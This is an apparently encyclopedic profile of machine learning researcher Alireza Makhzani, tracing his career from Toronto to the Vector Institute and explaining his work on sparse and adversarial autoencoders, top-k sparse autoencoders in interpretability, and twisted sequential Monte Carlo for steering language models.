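# Alireza Makhzani: career and research from the University of Toronto to the Vector Institute

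## Who is Alireza Makhzani, and how did he come to the Vector Institute?

Alireza Makhzani is a machine learning researcher and faculty member at the Vector Institute, a non-profit AI research institute in Toronto. He earned his doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Toronto under Brendan Frey, and joined Vector in January 2018. Much of his work concerns generative models, which learn the probability distribution of their data and can draw new samples from it. Today's AI text and image generators are examples.

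dblp's *Alireza Makhzani*, his page in a bibliography of computer science, lists 19 conference papers from 2011 to 2024, on subjects that range from radio signals to data compression and quantum physics. People who read about AI may know his name from *Adversarial Autoencoders* (2015), or from the 2017 paper that presented the computer game StarCraft II as a test for learning systems. Those who come from AI safety are more likely to have met it on a 2024 paper with Stephen Zhao, Rob Brekelmans and Roger Grosse, about steering language models by probabilistic inference.

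### Generative models, autoencoders and latent codes

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to turn an input into an internal code, using an encoder, and rebuild the input from that code, using a decoder. The code is called latent because it isn't in the data and the network has to learn it. If x is the input, f the encoder and g the decoder, the network is commonly trained by adjusting f and g until the squared error ‖x − g(f(x))‖² is small on average over the data. This is called unsupervised learning because the data needs no labels; each input serves as its own correct answer.

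Suppose a weather station logs every temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, giving records such as (10, 50), (20, 68) and (25, 77). The Celsius figure determines the Fahrenheit one, so an autoencoder whose latent code is a single number z could learn an encoder that keeps the Celsius figure and a decoder that returns (z, 1.8z + 32). The record (20, 68) then has the code 20, and the decoder reconstructs it exactly. A mistyped record, (20, 70), has the same code, so the decoder returns (20, 68), with a squared error of 4.

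The narrow code forces the network to learn how the two columns relate. If the code held two numbers, the network could copy each record unchanged without learning that relationship. A photograph has thousands of pixels, and the rule that links them is far harder to write down, but some restriction on the code must still keep the network from merely copying.

The weather autoencoder is not yet a generative model, because generating believable records also requires knowing which codes are likely. Its decoder turns any number into a consistent pair, even 400 into (400, 752), which no weather station will ever record. If the station's temperatures lie between −20 and 35, we can draw a code from that range, in proportion to how often each temperature occurs, and decode it. A simple tally is enough when the code is one number, but the distribution of a code with many numbers is hard to describe,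 and most codes picked at random may decode to nonsense.

In his thesis, *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Autoencoders* (2018), Makhzani worked on both problems. In the first part he made the code sparse, which means that only a few of its units may be active for any one input. In the second he trained the encoder so that the codes followed a distribution chosen in advance, which can then be sampled. The practical motive was a shortage of labels. A classifier that uses a good code, learned from unlabelled data, has less to learn from the few labelled examples available.

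### Education and internships

According to his Vector Institute profile, Makhzani received a bachelor's degree from Amirkabir University of Technology (Tehran Polytechnic) in Iran in 2010 and completed a master's degree at the University of Toronto in 2012. His first publications, three conference papers with Shahrokh Valaee dated 2011, 2012 and 2013, were in signal processing rather than machine learning. The profile does not name his master's supervisor, and the joint papers are not enough to show that it was Valaee.

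Two of the three papers are about recovering sparse signals, in which nearly every entry is zero. A signal known to be sparse can be reconstructed from far fewer measurements than it has entries. The 2012 paper uses iterative hard thresholding, which alternates between adjusting the current guess to fit the measurements better and setting all but its few largest entries to zero. The signals in that paper are "jointly" sparse, meaning that several of them share a pattern of non-zero entries. The third paper, from 2013, is about how a group of cognitive radios, devices that look for unused frequencies, can detect together which frequencies are free. He kept working on sparsity after he changed fields, and by 2014 he and Frey had published *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, the first of three conference papers they wrote together during the doctorate.

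As a doctoral student, he also worked at two of the best-known industrial laboratories in machine learning. In 2015 he was an intern with Google Brain, then one of Google's deep learning research teams, where he worked on generative models of images. *Adversarial Autoencoders* appeared as a preprint that November. In 2016 he went to Google DeepMind to work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, for StarCraft II. The resulting paper came out in August 2017 and lists Makhzani seventh of 25 authors. He later took a permanent post in Toronto.

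Sources disagree on when Makhzani received his doctorate. His Vector profile gives 2017, while the University of Toronto's thesis record gives June 2018 for both acceptance and convocation, the ceremony at which the university confers degrees. June 2018 is the safer date for the degree, because the profile's sentence about the doctorate repeats word for word a news release by the Vector Institute (2017) from 31 October of that year, more than seven months before the acceptance date in the university's record. He may well have finished the research in 2017 and received the degree the following summer, though neither source gives the date of his defence. If the June 2018 date is right, he began at Vector about five months before he formally held a doctorate.

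### The appointment at Vector

According to the October 2017 release, Makhzani was one of ten new faculty members and would join full-time in January 2018. The university, the federal and provincial governments and industry had jointly launched Vector earlier in 2017, according to the University of Toronto's *Eight U of T researchers named AI chairs*. Vector aimed to keep AI researchers in Canada and attract others, and it let them do pure or applied research, teach and work with companies. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was its chief scientific adviser, and Richard Zemel, later one of Makhzani's co-authors, was its research director.

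The ten appointments doubled the faculty, and most of the newcomers also had, or would soon take up, a post at a university or hospital. Jimmy Ba, for example, who had also studied under Frey, would become an assistant professor of computer science at Toronto. The release describes only Makhzani and the physicist Juan Felipe Carrasquilla as joining Vector full-time, so Makhzani's position did not come with a professorship.

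Later documents are consistent with this. On 31 January 2019 he spoke at the Fields Institute, a centre for mathematical research in Toronto, and the programme for the talk, *Probabilistic inference and generative models* (2019), lists Vector as his only affiliation. The talk was scheduled for three hours, and its abstract lists topics much like a course outline, from latent variable models to generative adversarial networks (pairs of networks in which one generates samples and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones). The Vector Institute's article about a machine learning conference, *Vector researchers presenting more than 50 papers at NeurIPS 2021* (2021), again calls him a faculty member.

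Vector's profile of Makhzani describes him as an adjunct professor in the University of Toronto's Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering, where he took his doctorate. An adjunct professor normally has a main job elsewhere and teaches or supervises at the university on the side. The post is useful to him because Vector grants no degrees. The profile is the only source here for the appointment, and it doesn't give a date. He probably did not have the title in December 2018, when the university announced which of its researchers had won a new national award. The university left out Makhzani, although he was among the winners, but counted Nicolas Papernot, who was not due to arrive until autumn 2019.

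### The Canada CIFAR AI Chair

The award was the Canada CIFAR AI Chair. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, leads the national AI strategy for the federal government, which gave the strategy 125 million Canadian dollars in 2017. On 3 December 2018, CIFAR (2018) announced the first 29 chairs, who included both established and early-career researchers. The French version of the announcement, CIFAR's *Nomination de 29 chercheurs à la première cohorte de titulaires d'une chaire* (2018), lists Makhzani among the eleven chairs at Vector. He is the only one of the eleven listed without a university or hospital post.

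The chair is a research grant, not a job. Mann (2018), in *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs*, reported that the 29 holders were to share 30 million dollars, which would cover graduate students' salaries, equipment and other direct research costs, as well as a personal stipend. That is about a million dollars each, and Davidson (2019), in *CIFAR expands Canada CIFAR AI Chairs Program to 46*, gives the amount per chair as "up to $1 million". One of three national institutes (Vector, Mila in Montreal or Amii in Edmonton) nominates each researcher, an international committee of scientists reviews the nominations, and CIFAR's board receives the committee's recommendations before the decision. The programme was a response to the loss of Canadian researchers to large American technology companies. For a new faculty member whose only employer was a young institute, a grant of this size would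 have covered much of the cost of a research group.

Vector and CIFAR disagree on whether he still holds the chair. Vector's profile still gave him the title in June 2026, but he was missing from CIFAR's list of chairs in both November 2025 and July 2026. CIFAR's list should carry more weight because CIFAR awards and funds the chairs. Vector's profile also shows other signs of being out of date, since its newest papers are from 2021, while dblp lists eight conference papers by him from 2023 and 2024 alone.

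The most likely explanation is that his term ran out. *Canada's top international AI talent grows to 80* (Davidson, 2019) describes five years of funding for each chair. If the first cohort had the same terms, Makhzani's funding would have lasted until about the end of 2023. CIFAR began renewing chairs in spring 2023. *Canada's AI leadership strengthened through new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (Sandusky, 2023) names seven Vector researchers, including Roger Grosse and Carrasquilla, whose chairs CIFAR had extended for five years after a panel review. Makhzani is not one of them. He is also not among the three renewals in *CIFAR welcomes five new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (Sandusky, 2024) or the twenty in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026).

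A missing name in one of these announcements proves little by itself. Papernot and Murat Erdogdu, both from the first cohort, are not among the seven of 2023 either, but both are still on CIFAR's list. Makhzani's absence from the list itself shows that his chair ended by November 2025. None of these documents gives an exact date or a reason. His absence should not be read as a judgement of his work, because turnover has been high. Of the eleven people at Vector who received chairs in December 2018, six were off the list by November 2025, including Carrasquilla, whose chair CIFAR had renewed two years earlier.

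His position at Vector does not depend on the chair. In June 2026, the institute's staff list gave his title as "Faculty Member", which it distinguishes from "Faculty Affiliate". This is the latest dated evidence of his position, but a staff list can be out of date and doesn't show how active someone is. His publications are a better, though limited, guide to his activity. The most recent on dblp is a paper on data compression from the NeurIPS conference of December 2024, but that page dates from February 2025, so it could not include later work. ML Anthology's *Makhzani, Alireza*, a listing of machine learning papers, had 22 publications under his name in July 2026, and the entries at the top were still from 2024.

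## What did he contribute during his doctorate?

Makhzani's doctoral work, like his thesis, has two parts. He began with sparse autoencoders, which he and Frey designed to learn useful image features from unlabelled data. A decade later, OpenAI used their central rule to search for recognisable concepts inside GPT-4. After sparse autoencoders, Makhzani worked on generative autoencoders that use ideas from GANs. Other methods outperformed these on an important benchmark within two years, though researchers elsewhere used the idea for other purposes.

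### The k-sparse autoencoder

The weather autoencoder could not copy its input because its code was too narrow. A sparse code can be much wider, because the restriction falls on how many units are active at once. Earlier ways of making an autoencoder sparse combined special activation functions, sampling steps and penalties, and some did not guarantee a sparse code for every input. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how far sparsity could go by itself, with a fixed limit of k active units. Training repeats four steps:

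1. Encode the input x as z = Wᵀx + b, where W is a matrix of learned weights and b a learned offset.
2. Keep the k largest entries of z and set the rest to zero.
3. Rebuild the input as x̂ = Wz + b′, using the same weights W and another offset.
4. Measure the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² and adjust the weights, but only through the k surviving units.

Suppose k = 2 and the encoder gives five units the values 0.9, −0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7. The autoencoder keeps the two largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the code becomes (0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0.7). The decoder then adds 0.9 times the first column of W, 0.7 times the fifth, and the offset. The columns are a dictionary of parts, and for handwritten digits they come to look like pen strokes. The other three units contribute nothing to this reconstruction, and training on this input does not change their weights.

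The second step comes from iterative hard thresholding, which Makhzani had used in signal processing before his doctorate. That method repeatedly cuts an estimate back to its largest entries, whereas the k-sparse encoder does so only once. The paper proves a condition under which one cut is enough. Let every column of W have length 1, and let μ be the largest overlap (absolute inner product) between any two columns. If the input is exactly a combination of k columns, with weights from z₁ (the largest) down to zₖ (the smallest), one cut finds the right columns whenever kμ ≤ zₖ/(2z₁). For k = 2 and weights of 0.9 and 0.7, μ must be no more than about 0.19. Real images are never exact combinations, so the theorem explains why the shortcut can work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

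To test the codes, Makhzani and Frey trained autoencoders on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits, without using the labels. They then froze the code and trained a simple classifier on it. With 1,000 units and k = 25, the classifier got 1.35% of the test digits wrong, compared with 7.20% from raw pixels and 1.60% from the best rival autoencoder. The error rose to 1.54% at k = 40 and 2.10% at k = 10. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, the best k-sparse code had an error of 8.6%, compared with 9.5% for the next best method. The lead disappeared when they then trained the whole network with labels. On MNIST, the k-sparse network's error was then 1.08%, compared with 1.05% for a rival that switches off units at random during training.

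Small values of k also caused "dead" units. A few units ranked among the k most active early in training and grew stronger, while the others were never selected and so never learned. Makhzani and Frey addressed this by starting with a large k, such as 100, and lowering it to 15 over the first half of training.

Their next paper, *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014), removed the need for such a schedule. A k-sparse autoencoder keeps only the largest activations for each input, whereas this method keeps each unit's largest activations across a batch. With a batch of 100 images and a sparsity rate of 5%, each unit keeps its five largest activations and sets the other 95 to zero. Every unit therefore learns from every batch, but the number of active units can vary from image to image. The error on MNIST fell to 1.20%, although this network had 2,000 units rather than 1,000.

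A convolutional version, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, was most useful when labels were scarce. With 300 labelled digits, its error rate was 3.47%, compared with 7.18% for an ordinary convolutional network trained on those labels alone. With 10,000 labels, the ordinary network did slightly better, with an error rate of 0.85% compared with 0.91%.

### The top-k rule in interpretability

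A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) internally as a long list of numbers, its activations. A single number often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes the list hard to interpret. Interpretability researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder on the activations. The autoencoder has far more units than the list has numbers, and the researchers hope each unit will stand for one recognisable concept, or "feature".

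Influential sparse autoencoders from 2023 obtained sparsity by minimising ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the penalty ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the code and λ sets its strength. The penalty shrinks every active unit, including those that should be large. It also controls the number of active units only indirectly, so researchers have to find a suitable λ by trial and error.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) replaced the penalty with the top-k rule, crediting Makhzani and Frey. This rule leaves the 0.9 and 0.7 in the example unchanged, and k directly sets the number of active units. The team found that top-k reconstructed activations more accurately than the penalised design at the same sparsity, and that the gap grew with scale. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million units and was trained on GPT-4's activations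 for 40 billion tokens.

Dead units became a problem again at this size. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of units died in some of the team's tests. The team cut the share to 7% in the largest autoencoder by starting the encoder as a mirror image of the decoder and giving dead units an extra training signal.

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Many units also still responded to more than one thing. The team added that using exactly k units for every token is probably not ideal, since some tokens may need more than others.

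*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes that last restriction. It keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so one token can use more units than another. Winner-take-all autoencoders also select across a batch, but they give each unit its own quota. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK gave better reconstructions than plain top-k.

Researchers still use the plain rule. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) uses it to trace how a language model comes to represent two languages, and calls it easier to train than the older design. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) applies it to reasoning in language models because it avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes.

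A larger doubt is whether sparse autoencoders of any design are worth using. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. Linear probes are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods matched the apparent successes of sparse autoencoders on several tasks, such as spotting poor-quality data, but left open whether sparse autoencoders might help elsewhere.

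The best evidence for top-k in particular comes from artificial data, where researchers know the right answer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 known features into lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time. When all features were equally common, top-k recovered 99.9% of them, while the batch version recovered 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, top-k recovered 43% and three rival designs recovered 7–9%. All the designs found mainly the common features. So the batch version's better reconstructions on Gemma don't prove that it finds better features.

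In the same study, Korznikov and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders on real models. They froze parts of the autoencoders at random values, so that those parts could learn little or nothing. The partly frozen versions performed about as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable their units were, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model. If a partly random autoencoder can pass the usual tests, passing them is weak evidence that the features are real.

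Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a weakness in the cut itself. If rewording a sentence lowers the 0.7 in the example to 0.5 and raises the 0.4 to 0.6, the third unit replaces the fifth, although the fifth is still well above zero. In tests on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, raising k from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but lowered the chance that a rare feature would stay active after a paraphrase from about 65% to 50%. In a separate test, extra training to keep the original features ranked above their closest competitors recovered nearly nine percentage points. Choosing k by reconstruction error alone may therefore produce less dependable features.

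It is hard to say whether top-k is better than other designs on real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *SynthSAEBench* that current benchmarks based on language models are too noisy to distinguish between them.

### Adversarial autoencoders

Sparsity stops an autoencoder from merely copying its input, but it does not make the codes easy to sample. *Adversarial Autoencoders* (Makhzani et al., 2015) presented a method that makes sampling easy by training the encoder until its codes follow a chosen distribution, called the prior, such as a bell curve. Makhzani's co-authors were Frey, Ian Goodfellow, and two researchers at Google Brain, Jonathon Shlens and Navdeep Jaitly. Goodfellow had been lead author of the 2014 paper that introduced GANs.

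In an ordinary GAN, a generator G turns random noise z into a sample, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that a sample is real. The two train against each other on one objective:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is the average over real data x in the first term and over noise z in the second. Training D raises the total by giving real samples high probabilities and generated ones low probabilities. Training G lowers it by producing samples to which D gives high probabilities.

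An adversarial autoencoder applies this contest to codes rather than images. The encoder acts as the generator, and the "real" samples are random draws from the prior. Training alternates between two phases on each small batch of data:

- In the reconstruction phase, the encoder and decoder adjust their weights to reduce the reconstruction error, as in any autoencoder.
- In the regularization phase, the discriminator first learns to distinguish draws from the prior from the encoder's codes. The encoder then adjusts its weights to make the two harder to tell apart.

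After training, new data is generated by drawing a random code from the prior and decoding it. If the prior were a bell curve, the weather station's encoder would have to stretch and squeeze the Celsius scale, instead of keeping the original figure, until the codes for the whole log formed a bell curve. The decoder would learn to reverse this, so a random draw would almost always decode to a plausible temperature.

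The variational autoencoder, or VAE, already pursued the same goal with a formula. Its encoder gives each input x a whole distribution of codes, q(z|x), and training penalises the KL divergence between that distribution and the prior p(z). KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is not symmetric. Makhzani and Frey (2017), in *PixelGAN Autoencoders*, use a result that splits the average penalty in two:

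E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))] = KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) + I(x; z)

In this equation, q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, and I(x; z) is the mutual information, which measures how much a code reveals about its input. Sampling only requires the first term to be small. Reducing the second term makes reconstruction harder, because the decoder needs informative codes. The adversarial autoencoder's discriminator compares only q(z) with p(z), so it does not penalize the second term. It also needs only samples from the prior, not a formula for it, which allowed Makhzani and his coauthors to arrange codes along a spiral in the 2015 paper.

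### Tests with few labels

For classification, Makhzani and colleagues split the code into a guess at which of the ten digits an image showed and a separate description of the digit's style. Each part had its own discriminator. A third training phase corrected the guesses on the few labelled images, while the other phases used the unlabelled ones. The tests used MNIST and SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers. The table gives the error rates, with those of the 2017 successor for comparison.

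| Method | MNIST, 100 labels | MNIST, 1,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline neural network | 25.80% | 8.73% | 47.50% |
| Best VAE listed | 3.33% | 2.40% | 36.02% |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 1.90% | 1.60% | 17.70% |
| Best rival listed | 0.96% | 0.84% | 16.61% |
| PixelGAN autoencoder (2017) | 1.08% | not reported | 6.96% |

The adversarial autoencoder roughly halved the VAE's error in two of the three tests, but it was not the best method in any of them. It could also sort digits without using labels in training. When it divided MNIST into 30 clusters and the researchers named each cluster after one labelled example, it misclassified 4.10% of the test digits. The researchers also reported better likelihood scores than earlier generative models, but warned that such scores were "deeply flawed". Makhzani later worked on better ways to evaluate generative models.

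By 2017 the method had fallen well behind on SVHN, where a competitor that was not a generative model had reached an error rate of 5.43% with 1,000 labels. Later work continued to use the idea of shaping a code with a discriminator. *Adversarial Auto-encoders for Speech Based Emotion Recognition* (2018) applies it to recorded speech, and *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021), a tutorial and survey, covers it alongside GANs. Makhzani and Frey saw a similar design in CycleGAN, a method for translating between two kinds of image without matched pairs, but their comparison doesn't show that CycleGAN's designers took the idea from them.

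### PixelGAN and implicit autoencoders

Makhzani's next two models address a weakness of the adversarial autoencoder. Its code has to hold everything needed to rebuild the image, including style, which is useless for telling a 3 from an 8. The PixelGAN autoencoder has a stronger decoder, which draws the image one pixel at a time, based on the pixels already drawn. This decoder can supply the style and leave the code to record which digit the image shows. With this model, Makhzani and Frey cut the SVHN error from 17.70% to 6.96%. With no labels, however, it did no better than the old model on MNIST, with an error of 5.27% against the old model's 4.10%.

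In *Implicit Autoencoders*, which he wrote alone under his Vector affiliation, Makhzani (2018) proposed a decoder that produces the whole image at once from the code and some random noise, avoiding the slow process of drawing pixels one after another. A second GAN replaces the squared error. Its discriminator receives an image together with a code and learns to classify the image as an original or a reconstruction. When a code fits several images, squared error favours a blurred average of them, while the implicit autoencoder can produce one sharp image that shares the original's content but differs in the details.

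### StarCraft II

Separately from his thesis, Makhzani was one of many co-authors of *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), so its results are not his alone. The paper introduced software that lets learning programs play the game, in which a player commands hundreds of units, sees only part of the map and chooses among roughly 100 million possible actions. The first programs played at a novice level on simplified mini-games but made no significant progress on the full game.

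## How did work with Roger Grosse and Rob Brekelmans lead to steering language models?

At Vector, Makhzani looked for better measures of generative models than the likelihood scores he and his co-authors had called flawed in 2015. He worked on this with Roger Grosse, and later with Rob Brekelmans, then a doctoral student at the University of Southern California. All the measures required estimating a partition function, a sum too large to compute. The group's methods for estimating it also worked on language models.

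### Estimating a partition function

A decoder turns codes into images. To find how likely it is to produce a particular image, we would have to go through every possible code, multiply the code's probability by the probability that it decodes to the image, and add up the results. Importance sampling instead estimates the sum by drawing a limited number of codes from a distribution that is easy to sample from and averaging their weights. A code's weight is its term in the sum divided by the probability of drawing it from that distribution. If the codes that contribute most to the sum are rarely drawn, nearly every weight is close to zero and the estimate is poor. Annealed importance sampling reduces this problem by moving the draws from the easy distribution to one that favors those codes, through many intermediate steps.

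In *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models*, Huang, Makhzani and colleagues (2020) showed that log-likelihood can fail to reveal a bad model, since it might fall by no more than 4.6 if a VAE generated garbage 99% of the time. They proposed instead plotting reconstruction error against the number of bits used to encode an image. Each point on the curve depends on a partition function, Z = ∫ p(z) exp(−β‖x − g(z)‖²) dz, where g is the decoder and a larger β demands a closer match to the image x. Annealed importance sampling already passes through increasing values of β, so the whole curve takes about as much computation as one likelihood estimate. The VAE that mostly generated garbage did visibly worse at the low-bit end of the curve. Adversarial autoencoders matched GANs there and reconstructed images better when they could use more bits. The curves can also mislead, since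 blurring a VAE's images improved its results at the low-bit end.

*Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues, 2023), the longer version of a 2022 conference paper, estimates how much a code reveals about its image. Makhzani is its last author. The estimate also requires a partition function, and the team used a general method to bound its logarithm from below and above. Averaging the logarithm of the weights over draws from the easy distribution gives the lower bound, and averaging over exact draws from the hard one gives the upper bound. Exact draws are usually unavailable, but the team had one for each test image because they had generated the image from a known code. For a GAN trained on small colour photographs, annealed importance sampling put the mutual information between about 480 and 488 nats (units based on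 the natural logarithm). A standard lower bound reached only 34 nats with a million samples, and would have needed at least e⁴⁶⁰ samples to match that estimate.

### The target distribution

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, adapted this recipe to language models. Stephen Zhao and Brekelmans are joint first authors, and Makhzani and Grosse are joint senior authors. They describe steering a model as sampling from a target distribution. Let p₀(s) be the probability that the original, or base, model writes the text s, and let φ(s) be a non-negative score for the finished text. The target is

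σ(s) = p₀(s) φ(s) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(s) φ(s)

and the sum runs over every possible text. The score might come from a checker of mathematical answers or a classifier that detects harmful text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings, can also be seen as aiming at a target of this form.

Suppose a model opens a review with A (probability 0.2) or B (0.8). The finished review is positive with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, and φ is 1 for a positive review and 0 for any other. The partition function is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, which is the chance that the base model writes a positive review. The target contains only positive reviews, so the share of reviews that open with A rises from 20% to 0.18/0.26, or about 69%.

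A language model writes one token at a time, so sampling from the target requires choosing the opening based on how the review is likely to end. This is easy to calculate with two openings, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens, far too many to sum over.

### Twist functions and resampling

A twist function ψ estimates how well a partial text is likely to score once it is finished. The optimal twist is the average score over all the ways the base model might complete the text:

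ψ*(s₁…sₜ) = Σ p₀(sₜ₊₁…s_T | s₁…sₜ) φ(s₁…s_T)

Here sₜ is the token at position t, and T is the length of the finished text. In the example, the optimal twist is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Sequential Monte Carlo, or SMC, uses twists to build K texts in parallel:

1. Extend each text by one token, drawn from a proposal distribution q.
2. Give each text the weight wₜ = [p₀(sₜ | earlier tokens) / q(sₜ | earlier tokens)] × [ψₜ / ψₜ₋₁]. The first ratio corrects for using q instead of the base model, and the second measures how much the new token has improved the text's prospects.
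3. Draw K texts from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. This copies promising texts and drops others.
4. Repeat until the last token, where the true score φ replaces ψₜ in the weight.

If q is the base model, ten reviews might begin with two As and eight Bs. Each A has a weight of 0.9 and each B a weight of 0.1, so the weights total 2.6 and average 0.26, which matches the partition function. Each draw in step 3 picks an A with probability 1.8/2.6, so about seven of the ten reviews that continue will open with A.

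The true score in step 4 corrects for bad twists. If a poorly trained twist gave A and B the same value, resampling would leave about two As and eight Bs, and only about a quarter of the finished reviews would be positive. The final weights would still exclude the negative reviews, and with enough samples, 69% of the rest would start with A. Bad twists waste samples, but the estimate of Z is still correct on average.

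A better proposal than the base model multiplies the base model's probability for each possible next token by that token's twist. In the example, this "twist-induced" proposal picks A 69% of the time from the start. Both openings then have the same weight, 0.26, so resampling has nothing to correct.

Statisticians already used twisted SMC, and other researchers had applied SMC to language models with rules that depended on at most the next few tokens. Zhao and colleagues learned twists for scores that depend on the complete text.

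### Contrastive twist learning

Since no one can compute the optimal twists for a real model, a neural network has to learn them. At each position t, the network's twists define a distribution πₜ over partial texts, proportional to p₀ψₜ. Contrastive twist learning minimises the sum of the KL divergences KL(σ ‖ πₜ) over all positions. Each update moves the network's parameters θ in the direction

E_σ[∇ log ψₜ] − E_π[∇ log ψₜ]

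where E_σ and E_π are averages over partial texts from the target and from πₜ, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The first term raises the twist on texts from the target. The second lowers it on texts that the current twists favour.

Suppose the network starts with a twist of 1 for both openings. A then opens 20% of the reviews under the current twists but 69% under the target, so training raises A's twist and lowers B's. The two terms cancel once A's twist is nine times B's. Only this ratio matters, because multiplying both twists by the same number leaves πₜ unchanged.

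Exact samples from the target may be too rare to train on, so the team usually generated a batch of full texts and weighted them by the true score instead. They chose this direction of the KL divergence because it penalises twists that neglect any part of the target. They hoped this would keep SMC from dropping texts that start badly but would finish well.

### Testing a sampler with two bounds

The recipe from the mutual information paper shows how close a sampler is to its target. SMC estimates Z by averaging the K weights at each step and multiplying the averages together. Call this estimate Ẑ. Then

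E[log Ẑ] in ordinary runs ≤ log Z ≤ E[log Ẑ] in runs that contain an exact target sample

In the second kind of run, one of the K texts is an exact sample from the target, and resampling always keeps at least one copy of it. The gap between the bounds is at least as large as the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between SMC's output and the target, so a small gap guarantees that the sampler is accurate.

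The example shows this with K = 1, if we treat the opening as the whole text and 0.9 or 0.1 as its score. With the base model as the proposal, the average of log w is 0.2 log 0.9 + 0.8 log 0.1 = −1.86, which is the lower bound. Under the target, A has a 69% share and the average is −0.78, which is the upper bound. The true value is log 0.26 = −1.35. The errors of 0.52 and 0.57 are the KL divergences between the base model and the target, one in each direction. With the twist-induced proposal and optimal twists, every weight is 0.26, so both bounds equal −1.35.

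Researchers can also use an estimate of log Z to test models trained in other ways. If q is the trained model, KL(q ‖ σ) is large when q often produces texts that are rare under the target, and KL(σ ‖ q) is large when q misses texts that are common under it. The second failure is easy to overlook because every text the model produces may look fine.

### Experiments

Zhao and colleagues first looked for rare toxic outputs from TinyStories, a small model that writes simple children's stories. Their target was ten-token continuations that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by sampling from the base model can take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and importance sampling from the base model generally found none. SMC with learned twists eventually produced tight bounds using the base model as its proposal, and the twist-induced proposal did so with orders of magnitude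 fewer samples. Resampling made no visible difference with the twist-induced proposal, so the gain came from using the twists to choose each token.

The team then compared six methods on three tasks. Contrastive learning and three older methods (RL, SIXO and FUDGE) learn twists. The other two, DPG and PPO, train a proposal directly. PPO is a standard algorithm for training chatbots on human feedback. Each cell gives KL(q ‖ σ) and then KL(σ ‖ q), and lower values are better.

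| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| RL | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

The toxic stories were 20 tokens long and were scored by the classifier's probability rather than a strict threshold. PPO did best in the first direction, which it is designed to minimise. Contrastive learning did best in the second, but it led DPG by only 0.05, and the team said their estimates might be off by up to 0.10.

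The review task used GPT-2 Medium to write ten tokens after "I bought this". Contrastive learning did best in both directions.

In the infilling task, TinyStories had to write 15 tokens that connected a fixed opening to a fixed ten-token ending. DPG clearly did best, while contrastive learning came fourth in one direction and third in the other. In a sample the team printed, the text from contrastive learning did not fit the ending grammatically. Exact training samples are easy to get here, because the model can write a whole story and the researchers can treat its last ten tokens as the ending. The team concluded that DPG may be preferable when exact samples are available and contrastive learning when they are not.

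The models were small and the texts short, so the results don't show how the method would perform on a modern chatbot. The comparison with PPO is also imperfect because PPO made four updates for every one by the other methods, although the team gave each method the same number of samples.

A twist built as a small network on top of the frozen base model adds little computation, but the toxicity and infilling comparisons used a separate copy of the model for the twist, which roughly doubles the computation for each token. Training took up to nine hours on one graphics processor. Checking the results can also be slow, since the 2,000 exact samples for the toxicity comparison took several hours to collect. For some targets there is no practical way to get an exact sample, so the upper bound is unavailable.

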